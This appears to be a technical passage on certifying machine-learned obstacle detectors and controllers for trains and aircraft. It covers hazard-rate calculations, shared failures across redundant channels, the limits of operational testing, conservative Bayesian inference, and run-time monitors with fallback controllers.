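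### How six channels produce one hazard rate

Gleirscher and colleagues limit their assessment to freight trains travelling at up to 120 km/h, because they found no reliable published failure probabilities for camera-based detection on faster trains. Only the obstacle detector uses learned perception. Conventional signalling still assigns the route, and conventional software decides how to react to a reported obstacle.

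The detector has three modules with two channels each. One channel uses hand-written image processing and the other uses a neural network. Each channel has its own camera, processor and power supply. A module reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does, and the train brakes unless all three modules report a clear track. The train therefore continues towards an obstacle only if all six channels miss it.

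The target is 10⁻⁷ missed obstacles per hour, the rate for SIL 3. Gleirscher and colleagues justify it by arguing that a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision. They cite a research project, ATO-RISK, that also identified SIL 3 as the strictest level needed. The rail standards set no figure for obstacle detection at GoA 3 or GoA 4.

#### The fault tree

The assessment starts with a fault tree for one module. The top event is that the module reports a clear track and raises no alarm when an obstacle is present. This can happen if the two channels disagree and the voter, which combines their outputs, mishandles the disagreement, or if both channels fail together, either in their sensors or in their image processing.

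Gleirscher and colleagues assume that development to SIL 4 has removed design errors from the voter, the communication links and the rest of the conventional software. That leaves hardware failures and kinds of obstacle that the perception software can't recognise.

#### Testing for kinds of obstacle the network misses

Gleirscher and colleagues then test statistically for blind spots. They divide the images that the network classifies as obstacles into classes. Two images belong to the same class if an engineer could gradually change one into the other without changing the network's output on the way. For the hand-written channel, a class contains all the images that take the same path through the code.

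Testers then draw random obstacle images from a large database until they have seen every class at least once. This is the coupon collector's problem, familiar to anyone who has tried to complete a set of picture cards. If class i comes up with probability pᵢ, the expected number of draws is

E = ∫ [1 − Π(1 − e^(−pᵢx))] dx, integrating over x from 0 to infinity.

For 100 equally likely classes, E is about 519. The testers then suppose there is one more class, of obstacles that the network reports as clear track, and that each draw has probability p_u of coming from it. They calculate how many draws would almost certainly reveal this class. If they make that many draws without finding it, they can conclude, at a stated confidence level, that any overlooked class has a probability below p_u.

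Dividing the images into classes shows testers which parts of the network they have exercised, but it doesn't reduce the number of images they need. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one image from a class with p_u = 10⁻⁵, they need 300,000 images, as many as the ordinary zero-violation formula requires.

In a later technical report, Peleska and colleagues extend this test by replacing the coupon collector's formula with simulation and putting known misses in separate classes. They then estimate the error as the rate of known misses plus p_u. In their worked example, the test requires about 450,000 images, and an overlooked class can have a probability of at most about 10⁻⁵.

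They compare the larger test with simply counting errors on randomly chosen images, which takes about 370,000 images to estimate an error rate of 0.04 to within 0.001 at 99.9% confidence. They still prefer the larger test, because random images that look varied to a person may exercise only part of the network. Following UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products, they also count a right answer as an error if the network reached it for the wrong reason. For example, a network that recognises a hat only by the face beneath it may not recognise a hat on a table.

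Peleska and colleagues tried their method of identifying classes on a network that classifies handwritten digits, because no public database of railway obstacles existed at the time. They planned to continue with a newly released set of German railway recordings. The experiment shows that the mathematics can be applied to a small image network, but it provides no error rate for objects on a track.

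#### Independence within a module

Gleirscher and colleagues then test whether the two channels in a module are independent. For each image, an existing algorithm identifies the pixels that led each channel to its answer. The researchers propose applying a chi-squared test, a standard check for a relationship between two variables, to these two sets of pixels. If the test finds a relationship, the developers have to retrain the network or change its structure.

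Bad weather could still affect both cameras. Gleirscher and colleagues expect at least one channel to detect fog or snow, because fog leaves no discernible shapes in successive images and snow turns the image into noise. The module then reports a failure and the train makes an emergency stop. This covers weather that ruins the image, but light rain or low sun could hide an obstacle while the rest of the image looks normal.

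#### The Markov model and the fusion of modules

A Markov model combines these errors with hardware faults. In each processing cycle, both channels sense, interpret and transmit, and the voter combines their results. A probabilistic model checker computes the probability that the cycle ends with a missed obstacle and no alarm, given that the module received either an obstacle or degraded data. The two channel error rates remain variables in the result, so an engineer can insert measured values later.

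Sensor and voter faults turn out to matter very little. The module's error probability is essentially the product of its two channel errors. With 0.04 for each channel, it is

0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016.

Gleirscher and colleagues assume two demands a day, meaning two occasions on which the module faces an obstacle or degraded data. A single module would then fail at a rate of 2/24 × 0.0016, or 1.3×10⁻⁴ per hour. They print about 6×10⁻⁵, which does not match their own inputs. Peleska and colleagues give the correct 1.3×10⁻⁴ in the technical report. The mistake doesn't affect the final result, which Gleirscher and colleagues calculate directly from 0.0016:

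2/24 × 0.0016³ = 3.4×10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

Two modules would give 2.1×10⁻⁷ per hour, about twice the target, so the design has three. The drawback is needless braking, because a false alarm from any one channel is enough to trigger the brakes. If each channel processed ten images a second and wrongly reported an obstacle in one image per million, the train would brake needlessly about every five hours.

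Peleska and colleagues suggest that with better channels the train could instead follow any two modules that agree. Two modules missing an obstacle would then be enough to cause a collision, so each channel's error would have to fall from 0.04 to about 0.025 to meet the target.

#### What the channel error has to mean

The value of 0.04 is an assumption based on published error rates for image classification. Its meaning is also ambiguous, because the Markov model treats each encounter with an obstacle as a single processing cycle, but a train travelling at 120 km/h takes 12 seconds to get from 1,200 to 800 metres away. At ten images a second, each channel has 120 chances to detect the obstacle before the train is too close to stop in time.

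As with Pai's no-entry signs, an error rate per image does not determine how often a channel misses the same obstacle in every image. The calculation needs the proportion of obstacles that a channel fails to report in time for the train to stop. Even a report at 300 metres may be too late.

### When all three modules miss the same obstacle

If all six channels were independent, their miss probabilities would multiply, so each could miss one obstacle in ten and the system would still meet the target, at 8.3×10⁻⁸ per hour. The system can tolerate far fewer failures that channels share.

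Let β be the fraction of one module's misses that the other two modules share. Shared misses alone then occur at a rate of

2/24 × 0.0016 × β = 1.3×10⁻⁴ × β per hour.

With β = 1%, the rate is 1.3×10⁻⁶ per hour, thirteen times the target. To meet the target, β must stay below about 0.075%, which means the sensors can share no more than about one miss in 1,300. Engineers commonly assume β is between 1% and 10% for redundant sensors in conventional safety systems.

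| How the misses coincide | Probability that all six channels miss an obstacle | Missed obstacles per hour |
|---|---|---|
| All six channels independent | 4.1×10⁻⁹ | 3.4×10⁻¹⁰ |
| Modules share 0.075% of their misses | 1.2×10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Modules share 1% | 1.6×10⁻⁵ | 1.3×10⁻⁶ |
| Modules share 10% | 1.6×10⁻⁴ | 1.3×10⁻⁵ |
| Modules share all their misses | 1.6×10⁻³ | 1.3×10⁻⁴ |
| All six channels miss the same obstacles | 0.04 | 3.3×10⁻³ |

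In the last row, the system misses an obstacle about once every 300 hours. The channel error is 0.04 in every row, so an engineer could not determine which row applies by testing the channels one at a time.

Channels that share no code, training data or hardware can still miss the same obstacles, because some obstacles are hard for any camera to see. Suppose 1% of obstacles are dark objects at dusk, and each channel independently misses half of these and 3.5% of all others. The average error is still 0.04. But all six channels miss one dark object in 64, so the system misses obstacles at 1.3×10⁻⁵ per hour, 130 times the target. Gleirscher and colleagues suggest adding radar and laser scanners to reduce the hazard rate further. These could also reduce shared failures, since radar does not rely on visible light.

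Shared failures also affect whether Peleska and colleagues' limit on overlooked classes is low enough. They accept a probability of 10⁻⁵ because it is tiny compared with a channel error of 0.04. That is reasonable if the other five channels detect the obstacles in the overlooked class. If every channel misses them, the class alone causes 8.3×10⁻⁷ missed obstacles per hour, eight times the target.

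#### Could the chi-squared test show independence?

The proposed test compares only the two channels inside one module. Gleirscher and colleagues assume that the three modules are independent because developers would train them differently and use different image-recognition software. Their calculation depends most on this assumption, but they propose no test for it.

Comparing the pixels that two channels rely on is also a doubtful way to find shared misses. Two channels that work well should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, so their pixels will be strongly related whenever the channels are right, and the test could reject them. It could also pass two channels that rely on different parts of an image but both overlook a grey car against grey ballast.

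A chi-squared test on the misses themselves would be more useful. If two independent channels each had an error of 0.04, both would miss the obstacle in about 592 of 370,000 independent obstacle images, give or take 24. An excess of 50 or more would be a clear sign that the channels' errors are dependent. Testers could therefore check the module error of 0.0016 quite accurately, if the images represent what trains encounter.

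The testers could not confirm the result for three modules with the same images. Even if all three modules never missed an image together, the testers could claim at 95% confidence only that the joint miss probability is below 8.1×10⁻⁶. This bound corresponds to a shared fraction of 0.5% and a rate of 6.7×10⁻⁷ per hour, nearly seven times the target. To show that the shared fraction is below 0.075%, they need about 2.5 million independent obstacle encounters without a joint miss. A single train with two encounters a day would take 3,400 years to collect them.

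A result of "no significant relationship" from a smaller sample shows only that the testers failed to find dependence. At a shared fraction of 0.1%, which is already too high to meet the target, 370,000 images would contain on average 0.6 joint misses, and the testers would have a better than even chance of seeing none.

If a developer could stage or realistically simulate the 2.5 million different encounters and observed no violations, the zero-violation formula would establish the target from direct tests of the rare event, without multiplying error rates. The safety case would then not have to prove that the channels are independent, though the redundancy would still make the system safer.

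### Redundancy under EN 50129 and UL 4600

Under EN 50129, redundancy counts as a defence only against random hardware faults, because copies of one design share its systematic faults. Using different designs may avoid shared errors, but the standard gives no rule for calculating how often the designs will fail together.

Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge this restriction. They treat the remaining errors in conventional software developed to SIL 4 as negligible, but not those in a trained network. They therefore conclude that an applicant cannot certify the detector under the European rail standards alone, and propose also using UL 4600, which allows a failure model to include systematic errors left by imperfect training. Peleska and colleagues add ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise when a function works as built but is not good enough for the situation.

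UL 4600 lets an applicant include a network's errors in the calculation, but following it does not make those errors independent. It also sets no numerical targets, so the 10⁻⁷ target must still come from a rail risk analysis. European applicants would have to persuade their assessment body to accept a standard whose examples and checklists come mainly from road vehicles.

Gleirscher and colleagues' assessment also relies on a rule in EN 50129 that a system with three channels needs no detection of triple faults if each channel's failure rate is low enough. They apply the rule to the modules because each fails less than 2×10⁻⁴ times per hour. But nearly all of that rate comes from perception errors, not from the random hardware faults that the rule covers. The safety case has to rule out a simultaneous miss by all three modules, so the applicant needs separate evidence about such misses.

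### The safe.trAIn safety case

The German project safe.trAIn followed the EN 50126 system life cycle for its driverless regional train and added steps for collecting data and for training and checking neural networks. Zeller and Schnitzer report that the project created and assessed an example safety case that covers only certain functions and AI-specific aspects. They report neither the assessors' findings nor a hazard rate.

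A passenger train would probably face a stricter target than a freight train, such as the EU's 10⁻⁹ per hour for accidents with multiple deaths. Gleirscher and colleagues' three modules would still meet that target in theory, at 3.4×10⁻¹⁰. But to meet it, the modules could share no more than about 0.0005% of their misses, and showing that directly would take around 250 million encounters.

#### A catalogue of concerns

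The project's safety argument relies on a method from *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024). A concern is a property of AI that may make a system less safe, such as inaccurate labels in the training data. A team of rail, safety and AI specialists lists the relevant concerns and breaks each one into specific goals. For each goal, they write a requirement that the evidence either meets or fails, and decide at which stage of development or operation to collect that evidence.

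Schnitzer and colleagues demonstrate the method on a network that marks which pixels of a camera image show the track. One requirement compares the network's performance on real and synthetic images:

|performance on real images − performance on synthetic images| ≤ a threshold set in advance.

The network could perform similarly on the two kinds of image but process them differently, so another requirement is to compare the activity of its internal neurons on each. For robustness, the network has to reach a minimum score under each relevant condition, including sensor noise, poor light, bad weather and dirt on the lens. The specialists excluded deliberate attacks on the images because they judged them very unlikely in their risk analysis.

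Schnitzer and colleagues give the thresholds only as symbols and leave the values to expert judgement, because it is often unclear how a component's score affects the safety of the whole train. For example, their performance measure divides the number of pixels that the network and the correct label both mark as track by the number that at least one of them marks. Suppose the track covers 20,000 pixels and the part beyond 500 metres covers only 100 of them. A network that fails to mark the distant part can still score 0.995, even though the system must detect obstacles there when the train is travelling at 120 km/h.

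The method is meant for systematic problems, not faults that engineers describe with a probability, so meeting all its requirements doesn't produce a value of ε. Meeting them can still support a bound, for example by showing that the test images are labelled accurately and cover the operational design domain.

#### Concerns without sufficient evidence

Zeller and Schnitzer discuss 22 concerns and identify existing methods that could provide the evidence for many of them. They list four concerns whose mitigation the project could not demonstrate.

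| Concern | Evidence or outcome in safe.trAIn |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate labels, unrepresentative data | Data-quality measures, some of which need expert interpretation |
| Overfitting, lack of robustness | Training curves, performance analysis and robustness tests |
| Poor design choices, missing documentation | Reviews and records of the development process |
| Differences between synthetic and real images | A theoretical argument, but no demonstration |
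| Unreliability in corner cases | Not demonstrated |
| Uncertainty in the network's results | Not addressed in the project |
| Data drift, meaning changes in operating conditions | Methods exist, but the project did not apply them |
| Concept drift, meaning changes in what counts as an obstacle | Considered irrelevant to this train |

Two of the unresolved concerns could directly cause shared failures. Recordings of real obstacles on railway tracks are scarce, and Peleska and colleagues expect developers to rely heavily on altered or generated images. If all three modules are trained on images from the same generator, and it renders fallen branches unrealistically, all three may miss real ones, and tests on images from that generator would not reveal the problem. Corner cases have a similar effect, because an unusual load on the track may be missing from every module's training data.

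A safety case therefore needs both a hazard-rate calculation, which shows how rare joint misses have to be, and a catalogue of concerns, which helps engineers look for the causes of those misses. For each concern, engineers could state in the safety case which modules it affects, since a dirty lens affects one camera but a biased set of training images may affect every network. They could then test the affected modules together on the same real encounters.

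Zeller and Schnitzer also call for checks during operation. To handle corner cases, the train needs a reliable way to detect scenes unlike its training data. To handle data drift, a monitor has to detect in real time when operating conditions change or the network's performance falls significantly. Such a monitor could stop the train before all six channels miss an obstacle, but only if it can detect the conditions in which they fail together.

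## Operating hours, monitors and fallback controllers

Once a learned controller is in service, every trip produces evidence about how it performs in real weather and light. But no fleet operates long enough to confirm a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, and retraining the controller can void the hours collected so far. Engineers can get more out of a limited record by combining it with what they already had reason to believe about the controller. They can also add a monitor and a fallback controller, which gives the learned controller a much easier target to meet.

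### The limit on operational testing

The zero-failure formula gives the number of failure-free operating hours a fleet needs to support a claim at 95% confidence. The last column is for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

| Failure rate claimed, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 9 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 5 weeks |
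| 10⁻⁷ | 3×10⁷ | 10 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3×10⁹ | 1,000 years |

EASA at first accepts networks only for functions in the top two rows, where operating hours could provide much of the evidence.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), call software "ultrareliable" if it fails less than once in 10⁷ hours. They conclude that no practical amount of testing can show that a program is that reliable. In their example, a single copy of a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years, before its first failure.

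*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches the same conclusion and explains why the requirement is reasonable. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. The paper also cites large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. In the fleet above, such a fault would cause an error about every 15 years, a rate of 2.3×10⁻⁸ per hour, which is 23 times the limit.

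Fixing the software as failures appear does not avoid the limit. Butler and Finelli examined a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first bug fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target for the ten-hour mission, and finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years.

A simulator can run much faster than real time. If 10,000 processors each simulated flight at 100 times real speed, they would cover 3×10⁹ hours in about four months. But those hours would test the controller against the simulator's gusts and images, so they cannot replace hours in service.

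Hours are also the wrong unit for a function that acts only occasionally. A train's obstacle detector can miss an obstacle only when one is on the track. If an obstacle appears once in 10,000 hours, a million hours without a collision include only about 100 encounters. At 95% confidence, those encounters show only that the detector misses fewer than 3% of obstacles.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 but also recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability that way is very hard.

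### What retraining does to the record

The hours in the table have to come from one version of the controller. Littlewood and Strigini note that even an attempt to fix a single fault in ordinary software can introduce a new one, with no upper limit on how much worse it could be. They see no way to regain confidence except to run the corrected program for a long time without a failure caused by the fix.

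The problem is worse for a neural network because retraining usually changes most or all of its weights slightly, so a reviewer cannot point to a part that stayed the same.

The interval between updates therefore limits how low a bound operating hours can support. If the supplier retrains once a year, the fleet of 1,000 aircraft collects at most 3×10⁶ hours on any version. Even with no failures, the bound at 95% confidence cannot fall below 10⁻⁶ per hour. With monthly updates, it cannot fall below 1.2×10⁻⁵ per hour.

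Engineers can sometimes recover part of the record by replaying old sensor data through the new network. Consider a network that either raises an alert or stays silent. If the new version would have made the same decisions as the old one throughout a recorded flight, the flight would have gone the same way. So

failure rate of the new version ≤ failure rate of the old version + rate of disagreement,

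where the last term counts the flight hours in which the two versions disagree at least once. Suppose both the old version's failure rate and the rate of disagreement are below 10⁻⁶ per hour, each at 95% confidence. The new version's failure rate is then below 2×10⁻⁶, at 90% confidence because either of the two bounds could be wrong.

Replay requires that the developers did not use the replayed flights to retrain the network and that the operator kept the images, about 10¹¹ of them for 3×10⁶ hours at ten images a second. Replay also works badly for a network that steers, because its commands will differ slightly from the recorded ones at almost every step and would have led to different images.

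### Conservative Bayesian inference

The figures in the table do not reflect anything that engineers knew before the first flight. Bayesian methods let the assessor express that knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown failure rate, and then update it with the operating record.

Littlewood and Strigini first consider an observer with no prior knowledge at all. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer's probability of a further t failure-free hours is

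t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The chance of another t₀ hours without a failure is therefore 50%. The formula gives a higher probability for shorter periods. After a million failure-free hours, the chance that the next 10,000 will also be failure-free is 99%. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a related proposal by Bishop and colleagues for self-driving cars, in which an operator expands the fleet in stages as safe operation supports predictions over longer periods.

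An assessor with a stronger prior can make a stronger claim, but hardly anyone can justify a complete prior distribution over failure rates. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor specifies only a few properties of that distribution. The confidence in the claim is then calculated using the least favourable distribution that has those properties.

#### Updating a stated belief

Suppose the assessor is 90% sure, before any flights, that the failure rate is at most 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, and wants to claim that it is at most 10⁻⁹. The least favourable prior places the 90% at exactly 10⁻¹⁰, the worst rate that the stated belief allows. It places the other 10% just above 10⁻⁹, where the claim is false but failures are still too rare to expose it quickly. After t failure-free hours, the odds in favour of the claim are

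(0.9/0.1) × e^(−10⁻¹⁰ t) / e^(−10⁻⁹ t) = 9 e^(9×10⁻¹⁰ t).

One year of failure-free flying by the whole fleet raises the assessor's confidence from 90% to 90.02%. Reaching 95% takes 830 million failure-free hours, or about 280 years of flying by the fleet. If the assessor is instead 90% sure of a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour and wants to claim 10⁻⁵, both 10,000 times higher than before, reaching 95% takes 83,000 hours, which the fleet flies in ten days.

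The assessor may also assign a probability to the software having no faults at all. If that probability is 0.9 and the assessor assumes nothing about the failure rate if there are faults, software that has run for t₀ hours without a failure has at least a 97% chance of running for another t₀ hours without one, compared with 50% for the observer who knows nothing.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) uses a more detailed set of beliefs. The assessor assigns a probability of 0.9 to the software being fault-free, 0.09 to a failure probability of up to 10⁻⁶, 0.009 to one between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, and the remaining 0.001 to anything worse. The conservative prediction of failure-free running approaches certainty as successes accumulate if the software never fails, but levels off at a lower value if it has failed even once, however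 many successes follow.

It can be reasonable to believe that a short conventional program is free of faults, but not that a network is when it has already made errors in tests. This belief is therefore more useful for assessing a monitor or a fallback controller than for assessing the learned controller.

The assessor must also state a belief about whether failures cluster. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives the example of an aircraft entering turbulence, which puts growing stress on its control system and makes several failures in a row more likely. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), ignoring even a slight correlation can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims. That paper extends the method so that assessors can include their doubts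 about independence and see how much confidence remains.

#### How much of the claim comes from the prior

The main objection is that an assessor's confidence in a very low failure rate comes almost entirely from what they believed before the test. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, the test lasts 1,000 hours, and an observer can conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours only if they essentially believed it already.

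A supplier's good record cannot easily justify such a prior. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n+1)/(n+2). A prior of 90% therefore requires eight earlier successes. Each of those products must have been shown to meet the same target, and no supplier can show that for 10⁻⁹ per hour. The earlier products must also resemble the new one, and few suppliers have eight similar learned controllers in service.

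Defenders of conservative Bayesian inference can reply that certification already relies on prior belief. An authority approves level A software because it trusts the development process, without giving a probability. Conservative Bayesian inference makes the assessor write the belief down, so others can ask for evidence and calculate how much the operating record has added. This is a good reason to use the method, but writing down a prior doesn't provide evidence for it. The method is most useful for targets around 10⁻⁵, where a few months of operation can outweigh a mistaken prior.

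The method can also help after retraining. Salako and Muhammad report that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues have extended the method to use safe operation before a change as evidence of safety afterwards, if the assessor has grounds to believe the change was an improvement. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that the old version met its target and 95% confident that the new one is no worse. Then, even before the new version has flown, the assessor can be at least 90% confident that it meets the target. For a network, the assessor needs separate evidence that the new version is no worse, such as replayed flights or tests in each kind of weather.

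### Run-time assurance

In run-time assurance, a monitor switches to a fallback controller when necessary, so the learned controller does not have to be as reliable. ASTM F3269, an industry standard, describes this approach for aircraft.

Call it a departure when the learned controller would take the vehicle out of the safe set unless something intervened. Suppose there is one departure in 1,000 hours, and the monitor or the fallback fails in one departure out of 10,000. The vehicle then leaves the safe set at a rate of

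10⁻³ per hour × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per hour.

Showing that the departure rate is below 10⁻³ per hour takes only 3,000 hours without a departure. Showing that the monitor and fallback fail with probability below 10⁻⁴ per departure takes 30,000 departures, all handled correctly. At one departure per 1,000 hours, collecting that many in service takes 3×10⁷ hours, as long as showing 10⁻⁷ per hour directly. The method therefore saves time only if engineers can produce departures deliberately, in a simulator or in supervised tests, and those departures resemble the ones that occur in service.

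False alarms add to the risk because each one hands control to a fallback that may fail. Suppose the monitor misses 5×10⁻⁵ of departures and the fallback fails in 5×10⁻⁵ of takeovers, which together make up the 10⁻⁴ in the example. If the monitor also gives one false alarm per 100 hours, there are eleven takeovers per 1,000 hours instead of one, and the total risk rises to 6×10⁻⁷ per hour. The actual risk may be lower because the vehicle is usually in a safe position when a false alarm occurs.

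The monitor also has to act early enough for the aircraft to stop on the taxiway. An aircraft is taxiing at 30 knots with its nose 10 degrees off the taxiway's direction. If the monitor reacts in 0.3 seconds and the brakes slow the aircraft at 6 m/s², it rolls another 24 metres and moves about 4 metres sideways. The monitor therefore has to intervene while the outer wheels are still more than 4 metres from the edge. A wider margin would allow for wet pavement but also cause more false alarms.

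#### Counting failures in the right cases

The multiplication is valid only if 10⁻⁴ is the probability that the monitor and fallback fail during a departure from the safe set. A monitor that works well on ordinary days may fail under the conditions that cause the network to err. Suppose 1% of departures happen in low sun, and the monitor misses half of those because it uses the same camera as the network. It then misses at least one departure in 200, and the rate is about 5×10⁻⁶ per hour, fifty times the calculated value.

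Experience with ordinary software is also evidence against assuming independence. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this partly to inputs that are hard for every version, just as some obstacles are hard for any camera to see.

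A long test without a joint failure proves as little here as it did for the obstacle detector. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, joint failures are a thousand times more frequent than they would be if failures were independent, yet testers would probably not see one in 100 years of running the system.

Service records can also make a monitor look safer than it is. Salako and Muhammad give an invented log of 50,000 decisions by a car's safety monitor, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. Two misses in 50,000 decisions is a rate of 4×10⁻⁵, which appears to meet the example's limit of 10⁻⁴. But if only 100 of those decisions required an intervention, the monitor missed 2% of them, which is 200 times the limit. A log that records failures without their type would hide this. Salako and Muhammad find that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors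 try to use them cautiously.

It is also hard to tell whether an intervention was necessary. If the monitor brakes and no accident follows, the vehicle might have been safe without braking. Salako and Muhammad recommend using data recorded before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it. That reconstruction needs a simulation, so its result depends on a model even though the data come from real operation.

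Engineers can avoid estimating joint failures if the monitor and fallback are simple enough that they may contain no faults. Whether they contain a fault doesn't vary with the sun or the weather, so it can't coincide with difficult conditions more often than chance. If the probability of a fault is at most 10⁻⁴, engineers can multiply by that figure instead of the failure rate per departure. However, the 10⁻⁴ is a prior belief and needs justification. It also covers only the logic of the monitor and fallback, not a sensor that gives both the wrong position.

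#### Can a monitor supervise a network?

Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, find compelling evidence that run-time assurance works in aviation but doubt that it transfers easily to networks. If the monitor and fallback are at level A, development rules require the network to be at least level C, and the designers may claim this reduction in level only once in the whole design. The monitor must correctly detect all the network's failures in all operating conditions, and no failure of the network may disable the monitor. Fenn and colleagues think engineers can meet the last condition by isolating the monitor, but they are unsure whether the others are achievable.

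Detection is the hardest part. Many monitors that detect unfamiliar images are themselves trained networks, so they need the same kind of assurance as the networks they monitor. The monitor from Sharifi and colleagues, which forecasts an aircraft's distance from the centreline, also needs this assurance because its forecasts come from a deep-learning model. It doesn't need access to the steering network's weights, which helps when another company supplied that network. The guard for TaxiNet has a related weakness, because its input comes from the neurons of the network it guards.

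A separate sensor would help, such as satellite positioning accurate to within a metre or two. That may be too coarse for steering but good enough for the monitor to detect that the aircraft is heading for the grass. Fenn and colleagues also consider a monitor with its own sensors for conditions known to degrade the network's performance, such as poor light. This monitor can detect only the conditions that engineers have already identified.

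#### Examples in service

The US Air Force has flown a form of run-time assurance on F-16 fighters since 2014. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot. It supervises a human pilot instead of a network, but the design problem is the same. The system must act early enough to avoid the ground but late enough not to interfere with deliberate low flying.

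Rail has a certified monitor in the European Train Control System (ETCS). On the Thameslink route through central London, software drives the trains under ETCS supervision, so the driving software can have a lower integrity level than ETCS. If a learned controller replaced that software, ETCS would still enforce speed limits and signalled stopping points, but it would not stop the train for a tree on the line.

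A train's fallback controller is simpler than most, because a stopped train is usually safe. A taxiing aircraft can also stop, but one in flight needs a fallback that can land it safely, or at least keep it safe until a pilot takes over.

### Monitoring a certificate in service

A monitor can also check the assumptions behind a proof. A barrier certificate supports its bound only if the expected value of B does not rise from one step to the next. Worn tyres or an unfamiliar surface can break this condition long before a vehicle leaves the safe set. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, test the condition continuously during operation. The monitor starts with M(0) = 1 and updates this number at every step:

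M(t+1) = M(t) × [1 + λ(t) × (B(x(t+1)) − B(x(t)))].

M behaves like the money of a gambler who keeps betting that B will rise, with λ(t) as the stake. If λ is 5 and B rises from 0.10 to 0.11, M grows by 5%. The monitor sets each stake from past observations only, and caps it at 1/B(x(t)) so that M can't become negative.

If the certificate is valid, every bet is fair or unfavourable. By Ville's inequality, which also underlies the certificate's own bound, the probability that M ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. For α = 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 20, and the probability of a false alarm over the whole run is at most 5%, however often the monitor checks. By contrast, an ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate, repeated independently at 400 steps, would almost certainly give a false alarm.

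The simplest choice is to stake 1/B(x(t)) every time, which makes M equal to B divided by its starting value. With α = 5%, the alarm then comes only when B reaches 20 times that value. If B starts above 0.05, the alarm comes only after B exceeds 1, when the vehicle may already have left the safe set. Cao and colleagues instead raise the stake when B has recently been rising and stake nothing when it has been falling.

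The 5% limit applies to one run, such as one taxi. To keep the chance of any false alarm over 1,000 taxis below 5%, an operator could set α to 5×10⁻⁵ for each taxi. This raises the threshold from 20 to 20,000, and M takes about 3.3 times as long to reach it if M grows by a steady percentage per step.

#### Detection delays

In simulations of two systems with valid certificates, the false-alarm rate stayed well below the limit. With a constant threshold for α = 5%, false alarms occurred in at most 0.9% of runs from any tested starting state.

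In an oscillator whose learned certificate was invalid from the start, M took about 300 steps to reach the threshold, and runs of 100 steps produced no alarm. At 30 knots, a taxiing aircraft with ten control steps a second would travel about 460 metres in 300 steps.

Cao and colleagues also simulated a robot arm controlled by a large pre-trained network. They introduced faults such as rotated commands or a constant push on the hand, and locked the arm's brakes at each alarm. They tried three thresholds, including one that starts low to favour early alarms and one that starts high to avoid them. The table also includes the oscillator.

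| System and threshold | Guaranteed limit on false alarms per run | Runs that left the safe set, no stop | Runs that left it, with a stop at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator, starts high | 5% | 42.9% | 22.7% |
| Robot arm, starts low | 27% | 46.1% | 10.6% |
| Robot arm, constant | 10% | 46.1% | 22.2% |
| Robot arm, starts high | 10% | 46.1% | 36.1% |

The best result therefore came with the weakest limit on false alarms. None of the 30 fault-free robot runs caused an alarm, but at 95% confidence this shows only that the false-alarm rate is below about 10%. The guaranteed limit also assumes a valid certificate, but Cao and colleagues trained the robot's certificates on only 20 fault-free runs per task and did not prove them valid.

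With the threshold that starts low, when an alarm came before the arm left its workspace, the median warning was 52 steps, or 2.6 seconds at the robot's 20 steps a second. Some faults pushed the arm out within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had collected enough evidence. Overall, stopping at the alarm prevented 77% of the arm's exits and 47% of the oscillator's. In the earlier example of a taxi bound of 10⁻⁷, the monitor had to catch 99.9% of broken assumptions to keep the added risk no larger than the bound. These systems are not aircraft or trains, but the gap between their rates and 99.9% suggests that a supplier would also need a faster monitor, such as one that measures the distance to the edge of the safe set.

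#### What an alarm or silence means

An alarm is evidence that the certificate's condition no longer holds, but the controller may still stay in its safe set. In one test, Cao and colleagues added a disturbance that invalidated a previously valid certificate. The monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs, yet none of them left the safe set. The right response to an alarm is to stop relying on the bound, either by switching to the fallback or by restricting operation until engineers have checked the model.

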